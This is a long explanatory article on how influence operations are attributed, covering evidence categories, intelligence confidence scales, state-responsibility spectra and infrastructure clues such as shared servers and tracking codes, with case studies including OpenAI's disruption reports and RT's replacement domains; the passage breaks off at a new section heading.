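# Attributing influence operations and establishing whether AI was used in them

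## What it means to attribute an influence operation

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive effort to shape what a group of people thinks or does, for the benefit of whoever runs it. Attributing one means making a reasoned claim about who is responsible and saying how certain that claim is. Governments attribute operations to justify imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. Social media platforms do it when they remove networks of accounts, and since 2024 AI companies have done it when they ban users who use their models for propaganda. Journalists and academic researchers also do it, usually with less data than the others.

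The International Burke Institute described itself as an "expert community" in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* linked social media posts promoting the site to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The people behind the accounts wrote their prompts in Russian, told the model to hide any sign that they were Russian, and connected through VPNs, which mask a user's location. OpenAI also checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts, including one on migration governance under the name of an Australian professor of food science, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

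The site was deceptive, and OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it did not name a company, agency or ministry that employed the operators. A handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how these people, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. The evidence does not establish that the Russian state was involved or who built the institute, so a headline such as "Russia built a fake think tank" would overstate it.

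### What counts as an influence operation

Definitions of an influence operation differ mostly in how much they emphasise deception. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, defines one as a coordinated set of activities meant to change an audience's perceptions or behaviour to the influencer's benefit. Read literally, this definition covers ordinary advertising. The earlier report on which it builds, *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), is closer to ordinary usage. It also says that the people who run such operations often behave in illegitimate and manipulative ways, and imitate normal participation in public debate in order to enter it.

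The European Union prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which covers manipulative, intentional and coordinated activity by foreign actors or their proxies that threatens political processes or values. Most of this activity is legal. The EU's diplomatic service publishes threat reports on FIMI. According to the fourth, EEAS (2026), more than a hundred countries were attacked in the previous year.

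Social media companies use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. A domestic political party or a firm selling diet pills can do this, so the term doesn't imply that a foreign state is involved. The term "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI) does imply foreign involvement. As Smith and colleagues point out, the "foreign" part often motivates an investigation, and nobody can establish that an operation is foreign without attributing it. Anyone who calls an operation FIMI has therefore attributed it, at least to someone abroad, whether or not they present evidence.

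Concealment separates influence operations from similar activities. RT and Sputnik are openly Russian state outlets, and Pamment and Smith treat attribution in such cases as fairly straightforward once an analyst has ruled out forgery. Attribution becomes harder if the same outlet publishes through a site that hides the connection. A lobbyist who declares a foreign government as a client is also acting openly, so the audience can discount the argument accordingly.

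Sincere agreement with a foreign government is much harder to distinguish from an influence operation. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, analysts classed channels as pro-Kremlin if they systematically spread messages that matched the Kremlin's line. One recurring message was that Ukraine's elites profit while ordinary soldiers suffer. A Ukrainian soldier could hold that view without any influence from Moscow. The classification is a reasonable way to collect leads for further work, which was the dataset's purpose, but analysts cannot use it to distinguish agents from sympathisers.

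### Four questions and four levels of precision

Attributing an influence operation involves at least four questions: whether the accounts and websites belong to one operation, where the people running them are, which organisation employs those people, and which state or paying client the work is for. Each question needs its own evidence, and answering one may not answer the next. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that the activity originated in Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. Those findings concern the country and the type of employer, but identifying any client would require separate evidence.

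One of two further cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) involved invented journalists. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes the most visible of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose column on the consequences of the war with Iran ran in a small Florida newspaper. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators placed nearly 100 articles under seven such names. The operators' accounts appeared to originate in Iran, but OpenAI did not identify the person or organisation responsible. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI thought it was probably a commercial influence-for-hire outfit. If so, the operators' employer and the sponsor are different parties, and identifying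 the employer would not by itself reveal the sponsor.

In the other October case, Russian operators ran a fake research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and hired local people to do its research. According to Antoniuk's account of OpenAI's findings, these employees seem not to have known whom they were working for. An investigator could therefore correctly identify the writer as a researcher working in good faith and still not know who the sponsor was. OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor, though it saw signs of a connection to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin.

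Smith and colleagues set out four levels of precision at which an attribution can stop:

1. Actors based in a particular country. The evidence identifies the territory and goes no further.
2. Individuals associated with a particular organisation, such as a foreign military, without evidence on whether they were carrying out government policy.
3. An organisation associated with a country or acting on its behalf. A procurement contract might supply the link.
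4. Particular individuals working for a particular organisation on behalf of a country.

The Burke Institute attribution stops at level 1, and the firm evidence for the Hoskins attribution stops there too. Every level assumes that the accounts belong together, so if they don't, the attribution is wrong at every level. Level 3 combines two quite different accusations, "associated with" and "acting on behalf of". Pamment and Smith give the example of the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll farm that Prigozhin founded. It probably acted for the Russian government or under its instructions, but the government did not own it, which let Vladimir Putin distance himself from it. Pamment and Smith complain that undefined phrases like "Kremlin-backed" don't tell readers what the state did. An attribution's precision is also separate from its certainty, since an analyst can be nearly sure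 which country was responsible but only suspect a particular ministry.

### The evidence grid

Analysts commonly sort evidence into technical (digital traces such as domain records), behavioural (how accounts post, share and coordinate) and contextual (content, timing, language, motive and political setting). Pamment and Smith made a grid of these categories against the source of the information. Sources can be open to anyone, proprietary to companies, or classified and held by governments, including intercepted signals and human informants. The 2026 version of the grid, slightly shortened, is below.

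| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Account and page activity, cross-posting, sharing, follower networks | Content, narratives, language, political context, who benefits |
| Proprietary | Data from a platform's own systems | As above, with fuller platform data | As above, plus earlier takedowns with suspected links |
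| Classified | Intercepted signals; company data obtained by warrant | As above, plus intercepts and human sources | As above, plus classified geopolitical assessments |

A further column covers legal and ethical judgments about the risk of a lawsuit, reprisals or exposing an informant. These risks matter when deciding whether to publish an attribution, but they are not evidence that it is true.

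The Burke Institute evidence falls into several of these cells. The site's registration date, February 2025, is open technical evidence. Accounts that did little except post the institute's articles are open behavioural evidence. The flattering index is contextual evidence, and so is the odd phrase "the Svetofor coalition" in an article about Germany. German journalists call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so OpenAI inferred that someone had machine-translated a Slavic text. The phrase suggests the original language but doesn't identify a country, because more than one country uses that language. The Russian-language prompts are proprietary evidence, but of a kind the 2022 grid does not list. Pamment and Smith published the grid four months before ChatGPT came out, with social media platforms'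 records in mind.

Some evidence fits more than one category. In a campaign about Ukrainian corruption, several Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes of each other. Smith and colleagues classify this as technical evidence, although their own grid puts cross-posting under behaviour, and they warn that the categories can look blurred. The classification hardly matters unless someone counts the observation twice, for example by writing that "technical and behavioural evidence agree" when both come from the same set of timestamps.

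Pamment and Smith developed the grid in response to what they saw as a broken system, in which platforms announced culprits but rarely shared the evidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopted the grid six months later. It kept the three categories of evidence, left out classified sources and the legal column, and added confidence grades from US intelligence practice. Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment (2025) revised the grid in *A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* for ADAC.io, an EU-funded research project. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, describes the new element as a more structured way to evaluate different types of evidence, where the original had mainly sorted them.

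In the November talk *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, Palmertz (2025) stressed that a conclusion should rest on several categories of evidence and never on a single indicator. Palmertz also said the framework should help analysts avoid both overattribution, which is drawing strong conclusions from weak or ambiguous signals, and linkage blindness, which is failing to connect related incidents over time. Avoiding one error can make the other more likely, since an analyst who is quicker to connect incidents will also connect more unrelated ones.

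According to Palmertz, the framework has informed the methods of Microsoft and the security company Recorded Future, and it is one of the foundations of the EU diplomatic service's matrix for exposing FIMI networks. This uptake gives investigators a common vocabulary, but it is weak evidence that the method produces correct attributions. Pamment co-wrote the 2022, 2025 and 2026 reports, and Microsoft adapted the 2022 report, so the uptake reflects one framework spreading rather than several teams independently arriving at the same design. Smith and colleagues tested the framework on real Russian campaigns. Such a test can show whether analysts find the framework usable, but not how often they would blame Russia for another actor's work.

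### Why cyberattacks are easier to attribute

The influence field borrowed its idea of attribution from cybersecurity, where the word already has several meanings. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, and only legal attribution counts towards holding a state responsible under international law. Cyber investigators have their clearest advantage over investigators of influence operations in technical attribution. Forensic evidence can usually show whether a break-in happened. Hacking groups also reuse tools and methods that specialists learn to recognise, which Smith and colleagues compare to identifying a painter by the brushstrokes.

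An influence operation takes place in public, largely through lawful acts such as posting, copying and sharing, so much of what an operator does looks like what everyone else does. It is also unclear where the operation begins and ends. Pamment and Smith describe a group that Facebook removed in 2018, which an adversary had created to inspire a demonstration. Hundreds of real people had signed up to take part. The adversary hardly created their grievance, so it is not obvious how much of the planned demonstration to attribute to the adversary.

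Investigators rely on context to attribute influence operations. Of the 59 published reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 95 percent analysed either narratives or the geopolitical setting. Contextual evidence is also the easiest to misread. Microsoft, which calls influence attribution "different in kind" from cyber attribution, notes that several countries often share the same priorities and that some have run false-flag campaigns, designed to look like another country's work. Asking who benefits can therefore point to several suspects or to the wrong one. Some influence operations also leave technical evidence, as cyberattacks do, because they use websites with registration and hosting records or accompany hacking. Where such evidence exists, an influence operation can be attributed about as firmly as an intrusion.

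### Whether the operators used AI

Whether AI was used in an operation and who was responsible for it are separate questions, and either can be answered without the other. In 2025 *Business Insider* and *Wired* withdrew articles published under the name "Margaux Blanchard" that were probably AI-generated, but it remained unclear who or what was behind the name. Investigators had attributed operations to the Internet Research Agency years before chatbots could write passable posts.

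Whether AI was used also has to be established separately for each task. In the Burke Institute case, ChatGPT wrote social media posts, while the sampled articles were mostly plain copies. OpenAI found that its models had not produced the site's country reports either, which leaves open whether another company's did. Antoniuk reports that much of the material published by the fake research centre in Latin America seems to have been original work by local employees, while the operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and audio scripts. "AI-generated propaganda" would be a poor description of either operation as a whole.

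The AI company's own records are the one place where evidence of AI use can also help identify who ran an operation. OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute started from AI-generated social media posts, and the accounts and prompts behind them led investigators to Russia. A reader who had only the posts could have guessed correctly that a chatbot wrote them, but that would not have shown which country they came from.

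## Confidence levels and degrees of state responsibility

OpenAI judged that the Burke Institute accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. One reader might take that phrase to mean slightly better than even odds and another to mean nearly certain, and neither could tell from it how good the evidence was. Intelligence agencies have been trying for decades to separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence for it is. Most people who attribute influence operations have borrowed the agencies' vocabulary, though not always accurately.

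### Likelihood and confidence

US agencies work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is usually called ICD 203. The directive distinguishes likelihood, the probability that something has happened or will happen, from confidence, which concerns the basis for that judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

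British agencies use a similar "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. Both scales have seven steps:

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
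| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The US and UK scales differ in places. A 42 percent chance that Iran ran a network is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one, which sounds much more alarming. If OpenAI was using "very likely" in the US sense, it meant 80 to 95 percent.

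The British agencies rate confidence separately from likelihood, as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The UK government describes confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations under a likelihood judgment. Stability is the useful part of that description because it concerns how much new evidence could change the judgment. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that Iran ran a network at 70 percent, one after a year with the account records and the other after a single anonymous tip. The next piece of evidence could easily move the second analyst to 30 or 95 percent, but probably won't move the first much. A minister who can wait should wait for more evidence in the second case, but would gain little by waiting in the first.

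In the US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that Vladimir Putin aimed to help Donald Trump win, but they differed over how well the evidence supported that judgment. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in it, while the NSA, which intercepts communications, had moderate confidence, as HuffPost (2017) reported.

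In practice, likelihood and confidence are harder to separate. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, calls them "separate but not separable". In its example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but has low confidence in this judgment. This makes no sense, because evidence that poor cannot justify near certainty. An analyst can, however, have excellent evidence that the chances are even. The paper also reports that US agencies disagreed about what confidence levels rest on. All of them put the quality of sources first, but only some also weighed assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. The paper reaches no firm conclusion on whether the agencies should keep confidence levels at all.

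Microsoft took its definitions for influence operations from this American tradition:

- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade.
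- Low confidence generally means that the information is questionable or implausible, too fragmentary or poorly corroborated for solid deductions, or from sources whose credibility is in serious doubt.

None of these grades has a percentage attached. Microsoft tells its analysts to express likelihood as well, with words such as "probably".

### What happens when the scales are merged

Smith and colleagues recommend that everyone who publishes attributions adopt a shared confidence scale and define each grade. To help, they line up several existing scales against numbers from 0 to 100. Two of the columns look like this:

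| Number | Words for probability | Microsoft's confidence grade, according to the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Almost certainly not true | Very low |
| 20–39 | Unlikely, improbable | Low |
| 40–59 | Even chance | Moderate |
| 60–79 | Likely, probable | High |
| 80–100 | Very likely, almost certain | Very high |

The third column is wrong about Microsoft, which uses three grades and no numbers. It also conflicts with the report's own text, which describes Microsoft's model as having three tiers. A more serious problem is that the table treats confidence as probability. An analyst who has hardly any evidence about who ran a network should have very low confidence in any answer, but under this table that would mean the suspect almost certainly didn't do it. The NSA's "moderate confidence" in the judgment about Putin would mean even odds, although the agency had endorsed that judgment.

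A merged scale also cannot express good evidence for an even chance, or distinguish a 70 percent likelihood based on account records from one based on a tip. The report itself uses the scale inconsistently. Its main case study rates confidence as "high" and defines this as a likelihood above 80 percent, which its table calls "very high".

### Counting the same clue twice

Probability can at least be calculated, and the calculation shows where attributions most easily go wrong. Suppose investigators suspect a marketing firm of running a network of fake accounts. (All numbers here are invented.) From past cases, they put the prior odds, meaning the odds before they look at the clues, at 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 percent.

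They then find that the accounts posted several articles hours before the firm's own website published them. They judge this ten times as probable if the firm runs the accounts as if someone else does. That figure is the clue's likelihood ratio. They also notice that the posts share some odd misspellings with the firm's articles, and they give this a likelihood ratio of 5. To combine the clues, they multiply:

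1/4 × 10 × 5 = 12.5

Odds of 12.5 to 1 are a probability of 12.5/13.5, or about 93 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent: under either hypothesis, knowing the first must not make the second any easier to predict. Here it does. Anyone who posts a copy of an article also posts its misspellings, whether or not they work for the firm. Once the investigators know about the copying, the misspellings are equally probable under both hypotheses, and their likelihood ratio falls to 1:

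1/4 × 10 × 1 = 2.5

Odds of 2.5 to 1 are a probability of about 71 percent, which is "likely" on ICD 203's scale. The double counting had raised it to 93 percent, or "very likely". If the misspellings had appeared in posts that the accounts' operators wrote from scratch, they could have been a separate clue, and 93 percent might have been right.

Real clues often overlap only partly. If the second clue still had a likelihood ratio of 2 once the first was known, the probability would be 83 percent. The result also depends on the prior odds. If those were 1 to 50, even the two independent clues would only bring the investigators to an even chance. The calculation also helps show what confidence means. Investigators who can't tell whether the second ratio is nearer 1 or nearer 5 have a probability between 71 and 93 percent, and the width of that range is a reason for lower confidence.

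Analysts can account for possible false flags in the likelihood ratios. Someone trying to frame the firm would also copy its articles, so the more plausible such a plot is, the weaker the copying is as evidence against the firm.

Smith and colleagues make a version of this error in the corruption case they use to test their framework. Analysts sorted more than 130,000 messages about Ukrainian corruption and picked out 86 incidents as pro-Kremlin, partly because their narratives matched the Kremlin's line. The final assessment lists the match between the operation's narratives and Russian state messaging as contextual evidence of Russian responsibility. But because the analysts had selected the incidents partly for that match, it would have appeared whoever was behind them. Other evidence in the case, such as instructions to supporters from a group called the Digital Army of Russia, doesn't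 have this flaw. Still, Smith and colleagues describe their classes of evidence as independent, and the narrative match adds much less than they suppose.

Reports by different organisations can overlap too. Lim's *Attributing Endless Mayfly* describes an operation that imitated news sites such as *The Independent* and Bloomberg. Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, investigated it for 22 months and found 135 fake articles. FireEye, a security company, and Facebook also pointed to Iran, but Facebook had acted on a tip from FireEye. As Lim notes, Facebook presumably had its own login records as well, so its finding added some support, though less than a wholly separate investigation would have.

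### From state-ignored to state-integrated

A government's involvement in an operation needs a separate scale from an investigator's confidence. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) proposed one for cyberattacks, arguing that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?". Healey thought investigators wasted effort tracing machines when they could hold a government responsible for major attacks launched from its territory or by its citizens.

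Smith and colleagues adapt Healey's ten steps to influence operations. The first two, "state-prohibited" and "state-prohibited-but-inadequate", cover governments that try to stop attacks and succeed or fail. They transfer badly. Most countries have laws against hacking, but a government that prevented every misleading political message from leaving its territory would have to censor its citizens. The other eight steps are more useful:

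| Step | The government's role | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-ignored | Knows about the operation and chooses not to act | Signs that officials knew |
| State-encouraged | Encourages third parties as a matter of policy | Officials repeat or endorse the messages, which fit state aims |
| State-shaped | Gives third parties some support, such as informal coordination | Messages change when the state's do; letters, shared events or shared board seats |
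| State-coordinated | Coordinates third parties and helps them, often covertly | Shared information, procurement contracts, technical support |
| State-ordered | Has proxies run the operation on its behalf | As above, plus proof of direct command |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials run it without the government's approval | Officials' involvement, plus proof that nobody authorised it |
| State-executed and state-integrated | Controls it directly with its own staff and resources | Proof of government control, staff and resources |

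Open sources can often support the second step and sometimes the third. From state-coordinated upwards, the decisive evidence usually sits in private files.

Blame doesn't rise steadily along the scale. Rogue officials come after "state-ordered", although a government that ordered an operation seems more culpable than one whose officials acted behind its back. Inaction alone isn't enough to classify an operation as "state-ignored", because it doesn't show that anyone in power knew. Governments miss most influence operations or judge them too small to bother with.

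### The patriotic contractor

The spectrum is hardest to apply to someone who would do the state's work unasked. A hypothetical marketing firm in Moscow, whose owner supports the war in Ukraine, runs a few hundred fake accounts that pose as Germans and complain about the cost of military aid. When the Foreign Ministry takes up a new theme, the accounts follow within two days. An official once shared one of the firm's stories. Investigators have proved that the firm runs the accounts, but they know of no payment or order from the state.

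The owner might be sincere and unpaid, might be showing off in the hope of a contract, or might already have one. The investigators would expect to see nearly all the same evidence in each case. Changing themes when the ministry does is listed as evidence that an operation is state-shaped, but a sincere owner who follows the news would do the same. The official may have come across the story online. Together these clues make it plain whose side the firm is on, but each has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for distinguishing between the three possibilities.

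The missing payment is also only slight evidence of innocence, because investigators who work from public sources would rarely see a payment even if there were one. Finding none in the firm's complete financial records would be much stronger evidence. Better clues would be activity that the sincere owner is unlikely to produce, such as accounts that take up a theme before the ministry announces it, or spending far beyond what the firm earns.

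A fair attribution would make separate statements about the firm and the state. There is high confidence that the firm ran the accounts. The state's role could be anything from state-ignored to state-ordered, with some evidence for state-encouraged and no direct evidence of anything beyond it. Calling the operation "state-sponsored" would therefore go beyond what is known. Citizen Lab faced a similar difficulty with Endless Mayfly. According to Lim, its researchers called the operation "Iran-aligned" with only moderate confidence because they could not rule out a false flag or a third party who sympathised with Iran.

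Smith and colleagues were bolder about the corruption case. They rated it "state-shaped to state-coordinated" with high confidence, while acknowledging that they had seen no payments or contracts. They cited amplification by state media, messages that followed official rhetoric, and the use of bots. That is a reasonable argument for state-shaped. A range can be an honest way to express doubt, but its upper end still needs support, and by their own list state-coordinated requires the kind of evidence they lacked. Their conclusion then describes the campaign as falling between state-shaped and "state-directed", which isn't a step on the spectrum.

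### How much proof each response needs

The proof a government needs depends on what it decides to do about the Moscow firm. In a public warning, it can say that the accounts are fake and that the people posing as Germans are in Moscow, without naming a sponsor. If the warning is wrong, the government can correct it, though it will lose some credibility. Sanctions require stronger proof because they freeze assets and name people, who can challenge them legally.

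No single threshold suits every response, because the right one depends on how bad a wrongful accusation would be compared with a failure to act against a guilty party. As a rough calculation, if the two are equally bad, acting makes sense above 50 percent. If a wrongful accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent. The 71 percent in the earlier example would justify a warning under the first assumption but fall well short of justifying sanctions under the second. The mistaken 93 percent would have exceeded both thresholds. Courts and sanctions authorities apply legal tests rather than this formula, but the same concern about wrongful accusation helps explain why they demand stronger proof.

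Legal measures such as sanctions must identify specific people, companies or states, so attributing an operation to "actors based in Russia" isn't enough. The evidence may also have to withstand an opponent's scrutiny, which is a problem if it came from an informant. Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge regulators' decisions and account removals in court, including measures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They therefore want analysts to record how they chose their material and what they couldn't establish. Platforms can avoid part of the problem by removing accounts for deception, which they can prove from their own records without showing who paid for the operation.

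Holding a state responsible under international law is harder still. For private actors, the usual test is whether they acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The legal scholar Mačák argues that these are three separate standards, any one of which would be enough. Courts disagree about how much control is required. The International Court of Justice requires the state to have "effective control" over how an operation begins, proceeds and ends, according to *Ransomware campaign*, a legal scenario from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway accept that test for cyber operations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a less restrictive one.

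On Healey's spectrum, a state-ordered operation would normally meet the legal test for state responsibility, while a state-encouraged one would not. The steps in between depend on the facts and on which test applies. Policy writers often use a much lower threshold. The think tank interface, for example, counts every cyber operation from state-encouraged upwards as "state-backed". A contractor can therefore be described as state-backed in a policy paper even though no state is legally responsible for its actions. Chatham House (2026) says this gap has been called a "normative safe zone" for proxies, and lists it among the reasons Russia finds cyber proxies attractive.

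In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), a formal model of deterrence when the victim can't be sure who attacked, pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. If a government never responds until the proof is complete, careful attackers learn that they can act freely. The model concerns retaliation, so it doesn't show how much proof a warning about fake accounts needs, but it is a reason not to apply the courtroom standard to every response.

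### Attribution as a political act

A government may choose not to name the culprit even when it has enough proof. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution*, argue that researchers have borrowed too much from cybersecurity and treated attribution as a technical problem of identifying the attacker. An influence operation exploits arguments that citizens are already having, so naming a foreign culprit is an intervention in domestic politics. Governments can't predict how the public will react, and each announcement changes the conditions for the next decision. Hedling and Ördén call this the "uncertainty loop".

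Domestic conditions can affect how governments attribute influence operations and respond to them, as three cases illustrate. In October 2016, US agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for stolen emails, but the Obama administration held back sanctions until after the November election, partly because it feared appearing to help Hillary Clinton while Donald Trump was warning of a rigged vote. In Germany in 2021, officials did not publicly attribute a smear campaign against Annalena Baerbock, the Greens' candidate for chancellor, which included doctored nude images. Reports had linked the campaign to Russia, but domestic misogyny also contributed. During the pandemic, European governments left it to the EU to name Russia and China, which spared them from appearing to blame their own vaccine sceptics.

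The American case is the best documented because official investigations later examined the delay. Germany's silence is harder to interpret. Hedling and Ördén define non-attribution as choosing to stay silent despite having evidence, but to outsiders this choice looks the same as not having enough evidence. They say they can't establish what caused each decision.

The best reply is that a government can time its announcement for political reasons without letting politics shape its findings. ICD 203 requires analysts to work independently of political considerations and to assess plausible alternatives. The rule alone is weak evidence that they do so, but the 2016 assessment has since faced unusually hostile scrutiny. Trump had called Russian interference "a total hoax", and in May 2025 his CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment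 on Russian Election Interference* (2025), with particular attention to the judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump win. The reviewers found procedural flaws but no reason to retract the judgment, and they called the overall assessment defensible, The Japan Times reported. They questioned the judgment's "high confidence" level but not the quality of a highly classified CIA report behind it, according to TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025).

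This is a single case, and the CIA was reviewing work it had helped to write. But a finding is unlikely to be just a product of politics if it survives a review ordered by people with strong reason to want it overturned. The confidence level held up less well than the conclusion, and the NSA had expressed only moderate confidence from the start.

The reply answers only part of Hedling and Ördén's argument. If governments announce some findings and withhold others for political reasons, the published attributions are a skewed sample, even if each one is sound. A country may appear in them often because it runs more operations than its rivals, or because naming it suits other governments.

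## Shared domains, servers and tracking codes as evidence

A website needs a domain name, a server and some software, and most of these leave public traces. When two supposedly unrelated sites use the same server or advertising account, investigators call it infrastructure overlap, and it may mean that one person controls both. A shared advertising account is stronger evidence than a shared server, because an account usually belongs to one business, while a cheap server can hold thousands of unrelated sites.

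### From one site to a network

A suspicious news site's registration record, which anyone can look up through a service called WHOIS, lists the company that sold the domain name (the registrar), the date of the sale and sometimes the buyer. If the same buyer's name or email address appears in a second site's record, that is strong evidence of a link, unless the details are false. But privacy rules and privacy services now hide most private buyers, often leaving only the registrar and the date. These are weak evidence on their own, because large registrars have millions of customers and thousands of people buy domains every day. Dates are more useful when dozens of similar names were registered within hours of each other.

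A domain's records also list its name servers, the machines that translate the domain name into the numerical address of a server. Most owners keep their hosting company's default name servers, so a match on those is usually worthless as evidence. A match on name servers that an organisation runs for itself is strong evidence of a link, because someone at the organisation has to set them up to handle each domain.

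A site's IP address leads to its server. A privately rented server may hold a handful of sites that all belong to one customer, whereas shared hosting puts hundreds or thousands of customers on one address. Investigators therefore have to count the other sites on an address before treating a match as evidence of a connection. Databases of past addresses also help, because a site that now hides its server may not have done so in its first week.

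A website needs a certificate for browsers to treat it as secure, and public logs record nearly every certificate that issuers sign. If one certificate covers two domains, the same person or group normally controlled both, although some hosting companies have put unrelated customers on one certificate. A shared issuer is very weak evidence that two sites are connected.

Tracking codes are often better evidence. A Google Analytics code in a page's source determines which account receives the visitor statistics, and few owners want a stranger's traffic mixed with their own. Sites with different owners can still share a code, for example when one web designer manages many clients' sites or someone copies a page along with its code. In 2023 Google retired the older codes, which contained an account number, so two sites under one account may no longer have matching codes. Advertising codes similarly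 determine who gets paid, but agencies sometimes pool many publishers under one account.

Payment records are the hardest to get because payment companies hold most of them and release them mainly to the police. Smith and colleagues think these records often provide the strongest evidence for attribution. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, but an investigator still needs other evidence to connect a wallet to a person. Unrelated operators rarely share payment details, except when a reseller pays for many customers' servers.

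VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, combined several of these steps in its report on Portal Kombat, a network of pro-Russian "pravda" sites. Starting from those sites' IP addresses, it found 147 more news portals aimed at Russian and Ukrainian audiences. It also searched for servers that used an identical favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, and found that the portals' pages were built on a common model. The IP addresses belonged to the network of Reg.ru, a large Russian registrar and host with a vast number of innocent customers, so they could not show on their own that the sites were connected. The icon and page design narrowed the search considerably, although unrelated sites can share both if they use the same off-the-shelf template.

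### RT's replacement websites

The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, examined how their material still reached European readers. They started from a list of known domains and looked for others that had any of four links to them:

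- RT's official social media pages had posted the address.
- The domains had name-server information in common.
- Both domains pointed to the same IP address, so that they opened exactly the same website.
- Both used the same Google Analytics code.

They counted a domain only if it matched on at least two of these. They found 19 alternative RT domains that people in the EU could open. Twelve were created after the ban, and in June 2022 about 3.3 million of their 3.8 million visits came from EU countries.

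Requiring two matches guards against coincidence only if the matches have different causes. Two unrelated customers of the same hosting company can share both an IP address and name servers, so they could pass the test without being connected. Balint and colleagues had stronger evidence. One of the name servers, ns1.rttv.ru, was RT's own, and they used "shared IP address" to mean that two domain names led to the same site. The domains created after the ban usually relied on name servers linked to Megafon, a Russian telecoms company with many other customers, so the evidence for those domains was mainly the shared IP address.

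Some domains were easy to attribute. In March 2022 RT's Spanish account told its Twitter followers to try actualidad-rt.com if the usual page failed. The registration record of an English-language site listed RT's parent company, TV-Novosti, as the owner. New domains also appeared in batches, including seven German-language ones on 6 April. Such replacements are easy to make. As Wildon said in ISD's *Workaround Russian propaganda sites slipping through EU bans* (2022), adding a hyphen to an address creates "a totally new domain". Three years after the ban, ISD's *Auditing the EU's ban of Russian state media 3 years on* (2025) linked 58 domains to 26 sanctioned entities, and most were still easy to reach.

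The 2022 study also left some sites unattributed. The researchers searched for the titles of RT articles about Ukrainian refugees and found five more sites that looked identical to RT but ran on servers they couldn't tie to it. They classed these as "mirror" sites and reported no clear indication that RT was involved. Another 112 sites carried whole RT articles. One organisation had registered seven of them, which connected those seven to each other but not to RT. The American company GoDaddy hosted 32 of the 112, and the researchers noted that this didn't make the company complicit.

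This caution was justified, because anyone can copy an article without access to the original publisher's systems. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), working with ISD and the University of Amsterdam, checked more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023 and found roughly 400 domains that had republished some of them. The domains included fake local newspapers and sites ostensibly about spirituality. Some may well have had a connection to Russia, but no one could tell which from the copying alone.

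In the ISD study, Balint and colleagues tied alternative domains to RT but could not identify any for Sputnik, although Smith and colleagues present the study as a case of tracing both. Because RT is openly a state outlet, tying a site to it also identified the sponsor.

### What fondfbr.ru shares with ordinary websites

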